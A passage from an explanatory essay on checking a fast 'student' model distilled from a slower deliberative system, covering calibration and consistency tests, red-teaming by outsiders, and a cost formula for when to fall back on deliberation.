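A developer can flag unfamiliar questions by training several students differently and checking whether they disagree, or by measuring how far a question lies from anything in the training data. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that students trained on well-calibrated targets have lower calibration error when the data change, and more stable confidence on inputs somewhat unlike their training data. But these methods can miss a question that resembles familiar ones in every feature the network uses and differs only in the one that decides the answer. KataGo, for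 example, treated the ring as fairly ordinary until the end.

### Before relying on quick answers

These limits suggest an order for the tests, beginning with the target, because the later ones can't reveal its mistakes.

1. Score the target on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, and which resemble the intended ones as closely as possible. For transit systems, these could be the costs of finished projects. If the target does badly, don't train a student on it.
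2. Compare the student with the target on at least 300 random questions of each kind that matters, and run the target twice on some of them.
3. Reword questions, reorder the options and ask for related probabilities, then count the contradictions.
4. Compare the student's confidence with known answers, separately for easy and hard questions. If it claims 90 per cent and is really right 80 per cent of the time, about 85 questions at that level of confidence will usually be enough to show it.
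5. Ask someone who didn't build the student to make it fail, and reward that person for succeeding.

The developer should repeat the second test on a small share of real questions as long as the student is in use, because the mix of questions will change.

After that, the choice between the quick answer and the slow one depends on costs. Let $e_S$ and $e_T$ be the chances that the student and the target are wrong about a particular question, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer, and $c$ the extra cost of using the target. It is worth returning to deliberation when

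$$(e_S - e_T)\,L > c.$$

Suppose the student is wrong 10 per cent of the time on questions like this one, the target is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the target costs \$10 more. Deliberation is then worth the money if a mistake would cost more than \$125. If a mistake would cost \$500, deliberation saves \$40 on average for the extra \$10. But if the student's stated confidence is 97 per cent, a developer who trusts that figure will expect to save only \$5 and wrongly keep the quick answer.

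Hubinger suggests a similar division of labour within amplification, in which the model could replace the human more often when it is confident and less often when it is uncertain. This works only as well as the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. It is safer to also return to the slow process when rewording a question changes the answer, when the question is unlike those in the tests, or when a mistake could not be undone.

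Deliberation doesn't help if $e_T$ is as high as $e_S$. The panel may be no better than its student at forecasting which party will govern a country in 20 years, and the money would be better spent on a plan that works whichever party wins.
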